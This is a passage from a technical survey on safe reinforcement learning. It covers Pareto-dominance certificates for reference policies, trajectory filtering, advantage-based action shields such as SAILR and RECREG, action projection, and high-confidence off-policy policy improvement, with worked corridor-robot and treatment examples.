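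The certificate relies on the polygon's straight edges. If the set of achievable results were a disc, the point of highest return would be undominated, but it would be optimal only if cost had zero weight.

The weighted sum is used here only to show that the reference is undominated, which requires only that a suitable weight exists. It would be a poor training objective when both measures need protection. Anyone can check a proposed $w$ by solving the ordinary single-reward problem it defines and confirming that no policy scores higher than the reference.

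### Improving strictly on both measures

To require a gain on both measures, replace $u$ and $v$ with a single number $t$:

$$\max_{x,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_R(x)\ge J_R(\pi_0)+t,\quad J_C(x)\le J_C(\pi_0)-t,$$

together with the flow equation. A strictly better policy exists exactly when the best $t$ is positive. This maximises the smaller of the two gains, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise treats problems of this kind as linear programs whose optimal weights define a single reward. In the corridor, the best policy takes the detour when crowded and goes fast on 60% of clear passages. It scores (6.7, 1.3), an improvement of 0.7 on each measure.

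The certificate is slightly different for ruling out a policy that is strictly better on both measures. No such policy exists if and only if the reference is optimal for some pair of non-negative weights that are not both zero. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes the same distinction, with non-negative weights for this weaker property and positive weights for full Pareto optimality. When one weight is zero, an optimal policy can still be dominated. Suppose two policies never cause harm, and one earns 5 points while the other earns 3. With no weight on return, both are optimal, although the first dominates the second.

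### Inconsistent rates of exchange

The certificate also shows why the reference can be improved. In the clear corridor, going slowly is at least as good as going fast under the weighted sum when $6-w\ge10-2w$, or $w\ge4$. In the crowded corridor, going slowly is at least as good as the detour when $6-3w\ge5-w$, or $w\le0.5$. No single weight satisfies both conditions, so some policy dominates the reference.

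Cost is again measured in collisions per 1,000 passages. By going slowly when the corridor is clear, the robot gives up 4 points of return for each unit of cost it avoids. When the corridor is crowded, it could avoid a unit of cost by giving up only half a point, but it doesn't. A designer can improve the policy by having the robot go fast more often when the corridor is clear and take the detour more often when it is crowded. Each unit of cost moved from the crowded case to the clear one leaves total cost unchanged and raises return by 3.5 points. Moving half a unit, the most that the clear corridor allows, gives the policy at (7.75, 2).

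The same comparison works in longer problems if the process can start in any state. A weight $w$ then makes the reference optimal exactly when

$$A_R^{\pi_0}(s,a)\le w\,A_C^{\pi_0}(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

An action that raises both return and cost sets a minimum for $w$, and one that lowers both sets a maximum. The reference is undominated if at least one positive $w$ satisfies all these bounds. A single action that raises return without raising cost rules out every positive $w$. No action in the corridor does this, so each change looks like a trade-off on its own, and the designer finds the improvement only by combining two changes.

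A reference that chooses at random must meet a stricter condition to avoid being dominated. If it takes two actions in a state with positive probability, both must be optimal at the same $w$, which usually fixes $w$ at a single value. Mixing slow and fast when clear requires $w=4$, and mixing slow and detour when crowded requires $w=0.5$, so a reference that does both is dominated. Luo and Pappas's results imply that with two measures, a policy can reach any point on the front while randomising in at most one state.

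This suggests that a hospital's average practice, which mixes the habits of many doctors across many patient states, can nearly always be improved on two recorded measures. But doctors who seem to choose at random may be responding to something missing from the records. Their choices could then be consistent, and the apparent room for improvement would come from an incomplete description of the patient's state.

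### When dominance is limited or impossible

No policy dominates a reference on the Pareto front. If the robot's reference policy already goes fast when the way is clear and takes the detour when it is crowded, that policy is on the front because it is optimal for every weight on cost from 0.5 to 4. Accepting another unit of cost would add at most half a point of return, and avoiding a unit would lose at least 4 points. A model trained to the exact optimum of a positively weighted sum of performance and safety is also on the front. The best policy under a fixed safety limit is too, if there is only one, because any policy that dominated it would also meet the limit and earn at least as much return. Beating such a reference on both counts requires a new option, such as a better sensor or another route.

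A policy can dominate a zero-cost reference only by earning a higher return while also incurring zero cost. To find such a policy, the designer can remove every action that incurs a cost or might lead to a state where some cost is unavoidable, then maximise return over policies that use only the remaining actions. If the reference already earns the highest return among these policies, no policy dominates it.

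Many standard algorithms have trouble with this case even when a better policy exists. Those that adjust a weight during training commonly assume that some policy meets the limit with room to spare (the Slater condition). *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) bounds the optimal weights by $H/\Xi$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\Xi$ is the spare room. With the reference's zero cost as the limit, there is no spare room and the bound becomes infinite. The same happens for any reference that already has the lowest achievable cost. The linear program needs no spare room, so it still determines whether a better policy exists.

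Whether a better policy exists also depends on which policies are available. Suppose the robot cannot sense crowding, has no detour, and must choose its speed in the same way everywhere. It can then reach only the points on the line from (6, 2) to (10, 7.5). Along that line, a higher return always comes with more collisions, so going slowly is undominated within this class. With a sensor and the detour, the robot can easily improve on the same reference in both return and collisions.

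Designers may also rule out random choices. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a randomised treatment rule is hard to explain to practitioners, since it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) proves that ruling out random policies never lowers the best achievable weighted sum, but it can exclude every policy that dominates the reference. For example, if the robot also has a medium speed that earns 7 points in a crowd with 8 collisions per 1,000 passages, a reference that goes fast when clear and at medium speed when crowded scores (8.5, 5). No deterministic policy dominates this reference, but going fast when clear and choosing slow or fast with equal probability when crowded scores (9, 5). The weight test correctly identifies the reference as dominated, but only a random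 policy dominates it.

The most serious limit is that the two measures may omit a harm the reference avoids. Suppose going fast disturbs people nearby, and the reference goes slowly partly to avoid this. With disturbance as a third measure, a policy that is no worse than the reference on any measure can never go fast. Its only alternative to going slowly is the detour, which lowers return, so the reference is now undominated. A weight of 0.5 on collisions and 3.5 on each disturbance certifies this, because it makes going slowly optimal in both corridors. The rates of exchange looked inconsistent only because the calculation left out disturbance.

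The linear program therefore cannot show whether the reference is wasteful or protects something unmeasured. In the vasopressin study, clinicians may have held the drug back partly because of side effects that the reward did not include. Before accepting a dominating policy, a designer should find the states where it departs from the reference and ask people who know the task why the reference acts differently there. Adding the measures they name can only shrink the set of policies that are no worse than the reference on every measure.

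### Discarding the reference's bad trajectories

It seems much simpler to improve on a reference policy by recording its runs, discarding those that went badly, and imitating the rest. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) gives conditions under which this works.

A trajectory $\tau$ is one complete run of states and actions, with total discounted reward $R(\tau)$ and cost $C(\tau)$. Let the bad set $B$ contain every trajectory with a return no higher than the reference's average and a cost above its average:

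$$B=\{\tau:\ R(\tau)\le J_R(\pi_0),\ C(\tau)>J_C(\pi_0)\}.$$

Remove these and scale up the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. If $P_0$ is the probability under the reference, the changes in average return and cost are

$$\Delta_R=\frac{\sum_{\tau\in B}P_0(\tau)\big[J_R(\pi_0)-R(\tau)\big]}{1-P_0(B)}\ge0,\qquad \Delta_C=\frac{\sum_{\tau\in B}P_0(\tau)\big[J_C(\pi_0)-C(\tau)\big]}{1-P_0(B)}\le0.$$

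Whenever the bad set has positive probability, $\Delta_C$ is strictly negative. The filtered runs are therefore safer on average and earn at least as much.

The paper's example has four possible trajectories, and only the policy's choices are random. One trajectory, with probability 1/6, has a return of 3 and a cost of 4. Removing it raises the average return from 3.5 to 3.6. It also lowers the average cost from about 1.83 to 1.4, based on the rewards and costs listed for each state, although the paper gives 2 and 1.6. A policy can reproduce the filtered distribution exactly by never making the choice that leads to the bad trajectory and adjusting its first choice to keep the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Changing those relative probabilities can lower the return. In another of the paper's examples, a policy avoids the bad trajectory but moves too much probability to a mediocre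 one, and its return falls to 4, below the reference policy's return in that example.

The guarantee holds only if some policy can produce the filtered distribution, a condition stated in the paper's first lemma. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the environment's dynamics may prevent this. Chance alone usually prevents it, because a policy controls the actions but not what follows them.

To see exactly when it fails, let $g$ be the probability, under the reference, that a run avoids the bad set given what has happened so far. Filtering changes the chance of the next state from $P(s'\mid s,a)$ to

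$$P(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{g(\text{history},a,s')}{g(\text{history},a)}.$$

No policy can change this probability, so the ratio must equal 1 for every possible next state. A policy can reproduce the filtered runs only if chance events, including the starting state, never change how likely a run is to turn out bad. This condition holds in environments without randomness but fails in almost any environment with accidents.

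The corridor example shows the failure. If each passage is one trajectory and a slow passage earns 6 points whether or not the robot collides, the bad set contains every passage with a collision. Removing those passages leaves a return of 6 and a cost of zero. No policy has a cost below 1, so this result lies outside the polygon. The robot goes slowly in all the remaining records, so imitating them reproduces the reference, including its collisions.

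Imitation can also worsen results. Suppose a reference policy takes a shortcut half the time and the main route the other half. The shortcut has an 80% chance of earning 10 points without a collision, and otherwise earns nothing and causes one collision. The main route always earns 4 points without a collision.

| | Return | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | 0.1 |
| Filtered trajectories | 6.67 | 0 |
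| Policy that imitates the filtered trajectories | 5.78 | 0.089 |

Filtering removes the runs in which the shortcut failed, so the shortcut appears in only four ninths of the remaining runs. A policy that copies this frequency still fails on one shortcut in five. Its return is lower than the reference's because it takes the shortcut, which is the more profitable route, less often. No policy could have dominated this reference anyway, since every mixture of the two routes is optimal when one collision counts as a loss of 20 points.

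Hoang and colleagues' experiments don't test the proposition directly. Their practical algorithm, SIM, matches how often states and actions occur instead of imitating whole trajectories, and it collects new runs as it learns. It also treats a run as bad if it has either low return or excessive cost, rather than requiring both. On six simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 18, SIM had the highest return of the methods that stayed safe. It started from a policy trained with a looser limit of 28, so the experiment tested whether it could meet a fixed limit, not whether it could dominate a trusted reference. They also tried the version their propositions cover, direct imitation with good and bad trajectories. In the two tasks they report, it produced policies with either low return or excessive cost. Limited data may have contributed, since this kind of imitation needs many samples.

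A sounder filter would compare choices by their expected results rather than by how a particular run ended. In the shortcut example, each route is better on one measure and worse on the other, so this filter would discard neither.

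## Testing each proposed action against the reference's own action

Discarding bad runs doesn't separate bad choices from bad luck. A system can avoid this problem by judging each action before taking it. At every step, a learner proposes an action, and the reference policy proposes its own for the same state. A test compares the predicted outcomes of the two actions. The system takes the learner's action if it passes and the reference's action otherwise.

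*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Antenna Tilt Optimisation using Shielding and Multiple Baselines* (Feghhi, Aumayr and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop of this kind for mobile phone antennas. Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal nearby, but too much tilt leaves some phones without coverage. A learner and one or more trusted baselines each propose raising, lowering or keeping the angle. One baseline follows the rules of an existing tilt algorithm, and another is a model trained on records of past adjustments. A neural network predicts the coverage, capacity and signal quality that would follow each proposal, and the system carries out the proposal with the best predicted result.

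The simulation modeled a city with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. The learner's reward started much lower than the baseline's without the test, but with it, the reward stayed close to the baseline's from the start and slightly exceeded it early on.

A second version follows a baseline with probability $k$ and otherwise takes the learner's proposed action, without comparing it to the baseline's action or checking it in any other way. $k$ starts near 1 and falls whenever the average reward over recent episodes is at least as high as the average over the episodes before them. While $k$ is near 1, these averages mostly reflect the baseline's performance, so chance alone could lower $k$ about half the time.

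The first version does check the proposed action against the reference's, but only one step ahead. A change of tilt persists, so the action with the best next reading may not have the best results later. The test also needs to judge return and harm separately, whereas Feghhi and colleagues combine their three indicators into one reward. Return and cost advantages meet both needs because they measure return and harm separately and include long-run results.

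### Why two advantages are enough

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, the identity that expresses the gap between two policies as a sum of advantages. To derive it, let $V$ be the reference's value function for return, and follow a new policy $\pi$ through a run $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$ On any such run,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]=-V(s_0),$$

because the value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Both policies start from the same distribution of states, so the average of $V(s_0)$ is $J_R(\pi_0)$. Adding the rewards along the run and averaging gives

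$$J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

For a given state and action, $R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ averages to $Q_R^{\pi_0}(s_t,a_t)$. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ leaves the advantage, so

$$J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_R^{\pi_0}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The same steps with $C$ in place of $R$ give the difference in cost.

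Now suppose the system accepts a proposed action only if

$$A_R^{\pi_0}(s,a)\ge0\quad\text{and}\quad A_C^{\pi_0}(s,a)\le0,$$

and otherwise draws an action from the reference. Call the resulting policy $\pi'$. Accepted actions contribute nothing negative to the sum for return. The reference's own actions contribute zero on average, because the advantages of a policy's actions, weighted by its own probabilities, cancel out. Each step's expected contribution to return is therefore at least zero, and its expected contribution to cost is at most zero. It follows that $J_R(\pi')\ge J_R(\pi_0)$ and $J_C(\pi')\le J_C(\pi_0)$. The new policy dominates the reference if it has any chance of reaching a state and accepting an action there that is strictly better on one measure.

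The argument does not depend on how often $\pi'$ visits each state or on where the proposals come from. The learner can be untrained, or its proposals can change over time, because the test always measures advantages against the same fixed reference.

### What the test rejects

In the corridor example, the reference always goes slowly and each passage is a separate run, so an action's advantages are the differences between its results and those of going slowly. Costs are again in collisions per 1,000 passages.

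| Corridor | Proposal | Return advantage | Cost advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | fast | +4 | +1 | fails on cost |
| Crowded | fast | +4 | +10 | fails on cost |
| Crowded | detour | −1 | −2 | fails on return |

The test rejects every departure from the reference, so the robot stays at a return of 6 and a cost of 2. Going fast when clear and taking the detour when crowded would give a return of 7.5 and a cost of 1.5. Passing the test is sufficient for doing no worse than the reference, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

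The designer could relax the test by applying it to a random mix of actions rather than to each action alone. This doesn't help in the crowded corridor, where a mix needs at least five detours per fast trip to be as safe as the reference, but more than four would lower return. If the detour had no collisions, it would save 3 units of cost instead of 2, and a mix could pass. Going fast 20% of the time, taking the detour 75% of the time and going slowly otherwise would raise return by 0.05 and lower cost by 0.25, although both new actions fail individually.

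The test misses these improvements, but it protects every state. The lemma holds from any starting point, so $\pi'$ has at least the reference's return and at most its cost from each state. People in the clear corridor therefore never face more collisions in order to reduce collisions in the crowded one.

A policy that passes the test in every state would also remain no worse than the reference if the mix of clear and crowded passages changed. The policy that goes fast when clear and takes the detour when crowded lacks this protection, because it is safer than the reference only if at least a third of passages are crowded. If crowding falls to 10% of passages, its safety cost is 1.9, compared with 1.2 for the reference.

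### SAILR and the cost advantage

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) bases its training method, SAILR, on the cost half of this test. In its setting, harm means a failure, where the agent enters an unsafe state, such as a fall, and the run ends. A policy's cost is its probability of failure, with later failures counting for less. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and stop after a failure.

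The trusted policy $\pi_0$ acts as a backup. The method blocks every state and action in the intervention set

$$\mathcal{I}=\big\{(s,a):\ Q_C(s,a)-Q_C(s,\pi_0)>\eta\big\}.$$

Here $Q_C$ estimates the probability of failure if the system takes an action once and then follows the backup, $Q_C(s,\pi_0)$ is the average of this estimate over the actions the backup would choose, and $\eta$ is a threshold. When the learner proposes a blocked action, the backup acts instead. If the estimates are exact and $\eta=0$, then by the lemma the combined policy is at least as safe as the backup throughout training.

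Wagener and colleagues prove that a positive threshold $\eta$ can add at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ to the probability of failure. With $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold must be at most 0.0001 for this bound to stay within one percentage point. In their experiments, they used thresholds between 0 and 0.2. At 0.2 the bound is 20, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A tighter inequality in their proof still allows a 95% chance of failure at that threshold, even with a backup that never fails. The theory therefore can't explain why the robot was safe at 0.2.

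SAILR also aims to train a learner that no longer needs the backup. Whenever the test blocks a proposed action, the backup continues the run in the real environment, but the learner's training record ends at that point with a penalty, which is −1 in the main theorem. An ordinary unconstrained learning algorithm then maximises reward on these altered records.

For this to work, every state must have at least one permitted action. The advantage rule ensures this because the lowest estimated risk of any action can't exceed the backup's average. A policy can always swap a blocked action for a permitted one, avoiding the penalty and continuing to collect rewards. The best policy for the altered problem therefore never proposes a blocked action.

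An appendix gives an example without this property, in which the learner has two routes. One earns a reward of 1 and then reaches a state where the only available action leads to failure, while the other earns nothing. With a penalty of −1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the first route scores $1-0.99=0.01$, so the learner chooses it and fails every time once the backup is removed.

Suppose training produces a policy $\hat\pi$ whose score on the altered problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. With exact estimates and a zero threshold, the two guarantees for running it without the backup are

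$$J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon,\qquad J_C(\hat\pi)\le J_C(\pi_0)+\varepsilon.$$

The comparator $\pi^*$ can be any policy, and $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that it would at some point choose a blocked action.

The proof of the second inequality divides failures into two groups. Failures without any blocked action are no more likely than they would be with the backup in place. Failures after a blocked action are no more likely than blocked actions. Each blocked action incurs the penalty of 1, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score chooses one with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

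The two measures have very different scales here. With $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible return is 100, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 is only half a percent of that return, but it allows the probability of failure to rise by 50 percentage points. A larger penalty reduces this allowed rise, because the safety term is $\varepsilon$ divided by the size of the penalty.

### The experiments with SAILR

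Wagener and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots. The first earns reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but it must stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so it can't complete the circle. Its backup brakes until the robot stops. The second, a running robot called the half-cheetah, earns reward for forward speed and must keep one part of its body between 0.4 and 1 units above the ground.

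On the first task, all three versions of SAILR did better than the constrained methods on return, safety after training and violations during training. On the second, they had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than those methods, and their final returns were comparable to those of *Constrained Policy Optimization*. The researchers ran 10 random seeds on the first task and 8 on the second.

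One version for the half-cheetah replaced the advantage with a rule that blocks an action if a model predicts a violation at the next step. It violated no constraint during training, but the learner was consistently unsafe without the backup. By the time the rule blocked an action, the robot probably had no safe alternative left. The versions that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe after training.

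Errors in the first robot's model also affected the results. One test used a model that assumed half the robot's true mass. At its top speed of 2, the robot needs about 2 units to stop along a straight line, but this model predicts 1. When this model was combined with a cost that registers only actual violations, violations mounted during training and both return and safety deteriorated. A cost that starts to rise half a unit before the boundary greatly reduced the violations. The main experiments used this cost, so their success depended partly on an added safety distance.

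### Using the backup itself as the comparator

Wagener and colleagues discuss the bound on return mainly for the best safe policy, which the test may block often. But the comparator can also be the backup. If the backup is deterministic, its action in each state has a cost advantage of exactly zero, so it never chooses a blocked action and $P(\pi_0)=0$. The guarantees become

$$J_R(\hat\pi)\ge J_R(\pi_0)-\varepsilon,\qquad J_C(\hat\pi)\le J_C(\pi_0)+\varepsilon.$$

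The learner therefore ends up at least as good as the backup in both performance and safety, up to the training error. The test doesn't measure return, but it always permits copying the backup, so a learner that maximises reward over the permitted actions can't earn less than the backup does.

This reasoning fails for a random reference. Suppose the robot goes fast in half of its crowded passages and slowly in the other half. It then averages a return of 8 and a cost of 8 in these passages. Going fast has a cost of 13, so the test blocks it, and the best remaining option is to go slowly for a return of 6. The learner is much safer but gets a lower return than the reference. SAILR's bound is too loose to rule this out. If a random backup has an even chance of choosing a blocked action at every step, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the probability $P(\pi_0)$ is about 0.98, and the bound allows a loss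 of 196 when the maximum return is 100.

Even with a deterministic backup, the guarantee on return applies only to the finished policy. During training, the learner may choose permitted actions that yield almost no reward. The theory also does not show how small $\varepsilon$ is when learning uses a neural network.

### Wrong estimates and unreliable backups

Small errors in the advantages can accumulate over a long run. If each accepted action is worse than its estimate by up to $e$, the total loss can reach $e/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.05 points of return per decision can total 5 points. For SAILR, an error of at most $\delta$ in every estimated probability of failure can raise the true probability of failure by about $(1+\gamma)\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With the same $\gamma$, an error of 0.001 can cause about 20 more failures per 100 runs.

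The designer can accept an action only if its estimated return advantage is at least $e$ and its estimated cost advantage is at most $-e$. This margin restores the guarantee when no estimate is off by more than $e$, but it also rejects small improvements. It can even rule out every proposal in a state where no action carries any risk, because all cost advantages there are zero and none reaches $-e$. MO-SPIBB, the method of Satija and colleagues, puts similar conditions on advantages that it estimates from records.

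SAILR's neural-network version has a related difficulty because it trains two estimates of $Q_C$ and two of the backup's value, then subtracts the lower value estimate from the higher $Q_C$ estimate. This makes actions look riskier than they probably are, and can make even the backup's own action appear to fail. A positive threshold offsets this. The researchers used 0.08 with the networks, but zero when they calculated risk from a model of the first robot.

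Wagener and colleagues require the backup to be safe only from the usual starting states. Suppose a robot ends up by chance in a state where the backup would fail 90% of the time. A rule that caps the risk at 5% might block every action there. The advantage rule permits any action with a risk of up to 90%, so the learner can look for a better way out. The overall guarantee still holds, because any action that makes such states more likely already has a higher risk. But if someone starts the robot in that state, a guarantee of being no worse than the backup gives them very little protection.

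Some backups also have actions that the learner lacks, such as an external emergency stop. If the stop is the only action that is safe enough in some state, the learner has no permitted action there and is penalized whatever it does. The guarantees for running without the backup then hold only if the designer gives the learner a safe alternative of its own.

If a system has several trusted backup policies, SAILR can combine them. It scores each action by the lowest probability of failure that any of the backups would achieve afterwards, and the combined backup takes the action with the lowest score. With exact estimates, this combined backup is at least as safe as the safest of the original ones from every starting state. The test on two advantages cannot be extended this simply, because the backup with the lowest risk in a state may also have the lowest return.

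### Learners that keep proposing rejected actions

A system can act safely even though its learner learns nothing about safety. Suppose the learner proposes a dangerous shortcut, the backup takes a safe route instead, and the training algorithm credits the shortcut with the reward for the safe route. Training then doesn't discourage the learner from proposing the shortcut, so the learner depends on the backup permanently.

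*RECREG* addresses this problem by giving every rejected proposal a value of zero and updating the value of the backup's action using the observed outcome. When rewards are never negative, no permitted action can be worth less than zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer a rejected proposal. Under this and other conditions, including a finite number of states and actions, the learner's values converge to those of the best policy that uses only permitted actions.

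Unlike SAILR's, the rule for rejecting actions caps the risk instead of comparing it with the backup's. Each step has its own limit, and these limits add up to no more than an overall ceiling. With a ceiling of 5% and a backup that fails once in 1,000 runs, the learner could fail up to 50 times as often as the backup and still stay within the ceiling.

*RECREG* compares the method with ProbShield, which is also given the transition probabilities but divides the permitted risk among the possible next states. The table gives average returns and the measured probability that a run has no violations.

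| Task | Required safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: return | ProbShield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

RECREG earned more on all four tasks. It was also safer on three, but in media streaming it fell slightly short of the required safety, by about as much as the reported uncertainty. ProbShield fell short by a similar amount on the colour bomb task. The methods differ in several ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of setting rejected actions to zero. Returns in media streaming are also negative, so if the learner trained on those rewards directly, zero would have made rejected actions more attractive than many permitted ones, although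 the update is meant to discourage them.

When actions are continuous, such as the force on a motor, a filter often replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action instead of the reference's action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects learning. If the safe forces run from −1 to 1, proposals of 1.2 and 5 both become 1 and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell that 1.2 was closer to the safe range. The paper calls this action aliasing.

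They compare two designs. In the first, the filter belongs to the environment, and the learner estimates the value of its original proposals. These estimates should be equal for proposals of 1.2 and 5, which leaves no slope to guide the learner back towards the safe range, although an imperfect estimate may still have some. In the second, the filter is the last stage of the policy, and the training algorithm differentiates through it. The slope is then always zero for unsafe proposals, because a small change in one doesn't change the force that the system applies.

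Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. They proved that the two designs produce identical updates for the algorithm A2C, whose policy is stochastic. For TD3, whose policy is deterministic, placing the filter in the environment worked slightly worse on the pendulum but clearly better on the three harder tasks, where some runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge.

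The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposal and the nearest safe action. In the example, a proposal of 5 then scores much worse than one of 1.2. If the filter is part of the environment, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward. If it is part of the policy, the designer can add the current distance to the training loss, or train a second value function to predict future penalties. The researchers propose the second value function because it can move the policy into the interior of the safe range, while penalising only the current distance moves it no further than the edge.

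Both remedies for the filter inside the policy improved TD3's results on all four tasks. Predicting future penalties worked better on the two balancing tasks and energy management, while using the current distance worked better for navigation, where the shortest paths pass close to obstacles. The better remedy always did at least as well as the environment design with its own penalty, but the policy design took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. These comparisons use the best of four penalty strengths for each method, so a designer who picks a strength in advance may see smaller gains. For A2C, penalties helped on three tasks and slightly lowered returns in navigation.

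Projection has no fallback with a trusted return, because it chooses the safe action nearest to the learner's proposal. If the proposal is poor, that action may earn far less than the reference would.

### Blocking harm alone or protecting return as well

A filter that blocks only unsafe actions would let the corridor robot take the detour when the corridor is crowded. A learner that hasn't yet discovered the best permitted action may take the detour every time, which lowers its return from 6 to 5.5. Adding the return test keeps the robot's return at least as high as the reference's from the first passage onwards.

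The extra test on return can also prevent the learner from finding a better policy, because a return advantage is calculated as if the reference took over after one action. Suppose the crowded corridor has a side door leading to a lift, and the reference, which never uses lifts, earns 6 points at a cost of 3. If the robot went through the door and the reference then took over, it would turn back and earn 5 points at a cost of 2. The return test therefore rules out the door, even though going on to take the lift would earn 9 points at a cost of 2. A filter on cost alone permits both steps, so a learner can find the lift, although it may earn only 5 points on some passages before it does.

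A designer who can accept low returns during training, but no extra harm, can therefore apply the cost test to every action and compare returns only after training, before the finished policy replaces the reference. If the learner is treating patients and return measures their survival, a fall in return during training is itself a harm, so the learner has to pass both tests from its first decision.

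## Improving on recorded behaviour with statistical confidence

Testing actions one at a time works only if the estimated advantages are accurate. A hospital that can't experiment on its patients must estimate these advantages from records, which mostly cover the treatments its doctors already prefer. The methods for this problem originally dealt only with return, so we drop the subscript from $J_R$ and write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's return.

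### Why the highest estimate is often too high

Suppose the usual treatment succeeds in 60% of cases, and the records show this accurately. Three alternatives each succeed in 50% of cases, but doctors have tried each only twice. The chance that at least one alternative worked both times, and so has an estimated success rate of 100%, is $1-0.75^3$, or 58%. A learner that picks the highest estimate will therefore choose a worse treatment more than half the time. Each estimate is right on average, and the error comes from choosing the largest.

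In a longer problem the error spreads, because a learner calculates each state's value from the estimated values of the states that follow. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes this as a central difficulty of learning from fixed data, where the values of rarely recorded actions can depend on extrapolation. A larger data set may not help much. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes found in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) that a reference policy may take some actions so rarely that even a large data set contains them only once or twice.

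The reference policy is a useful fallback because the designer can measure its performance directly from the records. The designer can keep it wherever the evidence for a change is weak, either by rejecting a new policy as a whole or by deciding state by state.

### Testing a whole policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tests whole policies. The user sets a required return and a maximum probability of error $\delta$, and the algorithm takes five steps.

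1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for a candidate policy that looks good and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Reweight the test runs to estimate what the candidate would have earned.
4. Calculate a lower bound that exceeds the candidate's true return with probability at most $\delta$.
5. Return the candidate if this bound reaches the required return. Otherwise report that there is no solution, which leaves the reference in use.

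Splitting the runs keeps the learner's mistake from recurring in the test. Each policy tested on the same runs raises the chance of an error, and a search over thousands of policies would almost certainly find a bad one that passed by luck. With the split, only one candidate is tested, on runs that were not used to choose it.

In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the required return to an estimate of the reference's return, so the guarantee applies to that estimate rather than to the reference's true return. If the reference's true return is 0.60 but the estimate is 0.58, a policy with a true return of 0.59 meets the requirement despite performing worse than the reference.

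### Importance weights and their variance

The weight of a recorded run is the product of the ratios for its individual actions:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If the reference has some chance of taking any action that the candidate might take, the average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of $J(\pi)$, but it can vary widely from one data set to another.

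Suppose the reference chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the candidate chooses action A 90% of the time. Each A multiplies a run's weight by 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.2. Every run earns the maximum return of 1, so the candidate's true expected return is 1. The last column gives the number of runs needed for a standard error of 0.05.

| Steps per run | Largest weight | Standard deviation of the weights | Runs needed |
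|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 256 |
| 5 | 18.9 | 3.3 | about 4,300 |
| 10 | 357 | 11.8 | about 56,000 |
| 20 | about 127,000 | 141 | about 7.9 million |

With ten steps, only 5.5% of the reference policy's runs contain at least eight As, but they account for 93% of the expected total weight. A small data set may contain too few of these runs or one too many.

A candidate closer to the reference has less extreme weights. If the candidate chose A 70% of the time, ten-step runs would require about 1,400 records instead of 56,000. When data are scarce, Thomas and colleagues search only over mixtures of the reference and another policy, and choose the proportions by cross-validation. They do this to avoid candidates that look good on the training set but fail the test.

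### From an estimate to a lower bound

Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and cap each weighted return at a number $c$. The cap can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the true return. With $n$ capped results, an average of $\bar Y$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the bound is

$$\bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

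Suppose the average is 0.7, the standard deviation is 1, the cap is 5 and $\delta=0.05$. With 400 test runs, the lower bound is 0.46, which is below the reference's 0.6, so the candidate fails. With 4,000 runs, the bound rises to 0.65 and the candidate passes.

Student's t-test would give a bound of 0.62 with only 400 runs, but it assumes the average is normally distributed. A few huge weights can make that assumption false. Thomas and colleagues also try a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. They call algorithms that use either method "semi-safe", because the guarantee depends on an assumption that is reasonable but usually false.

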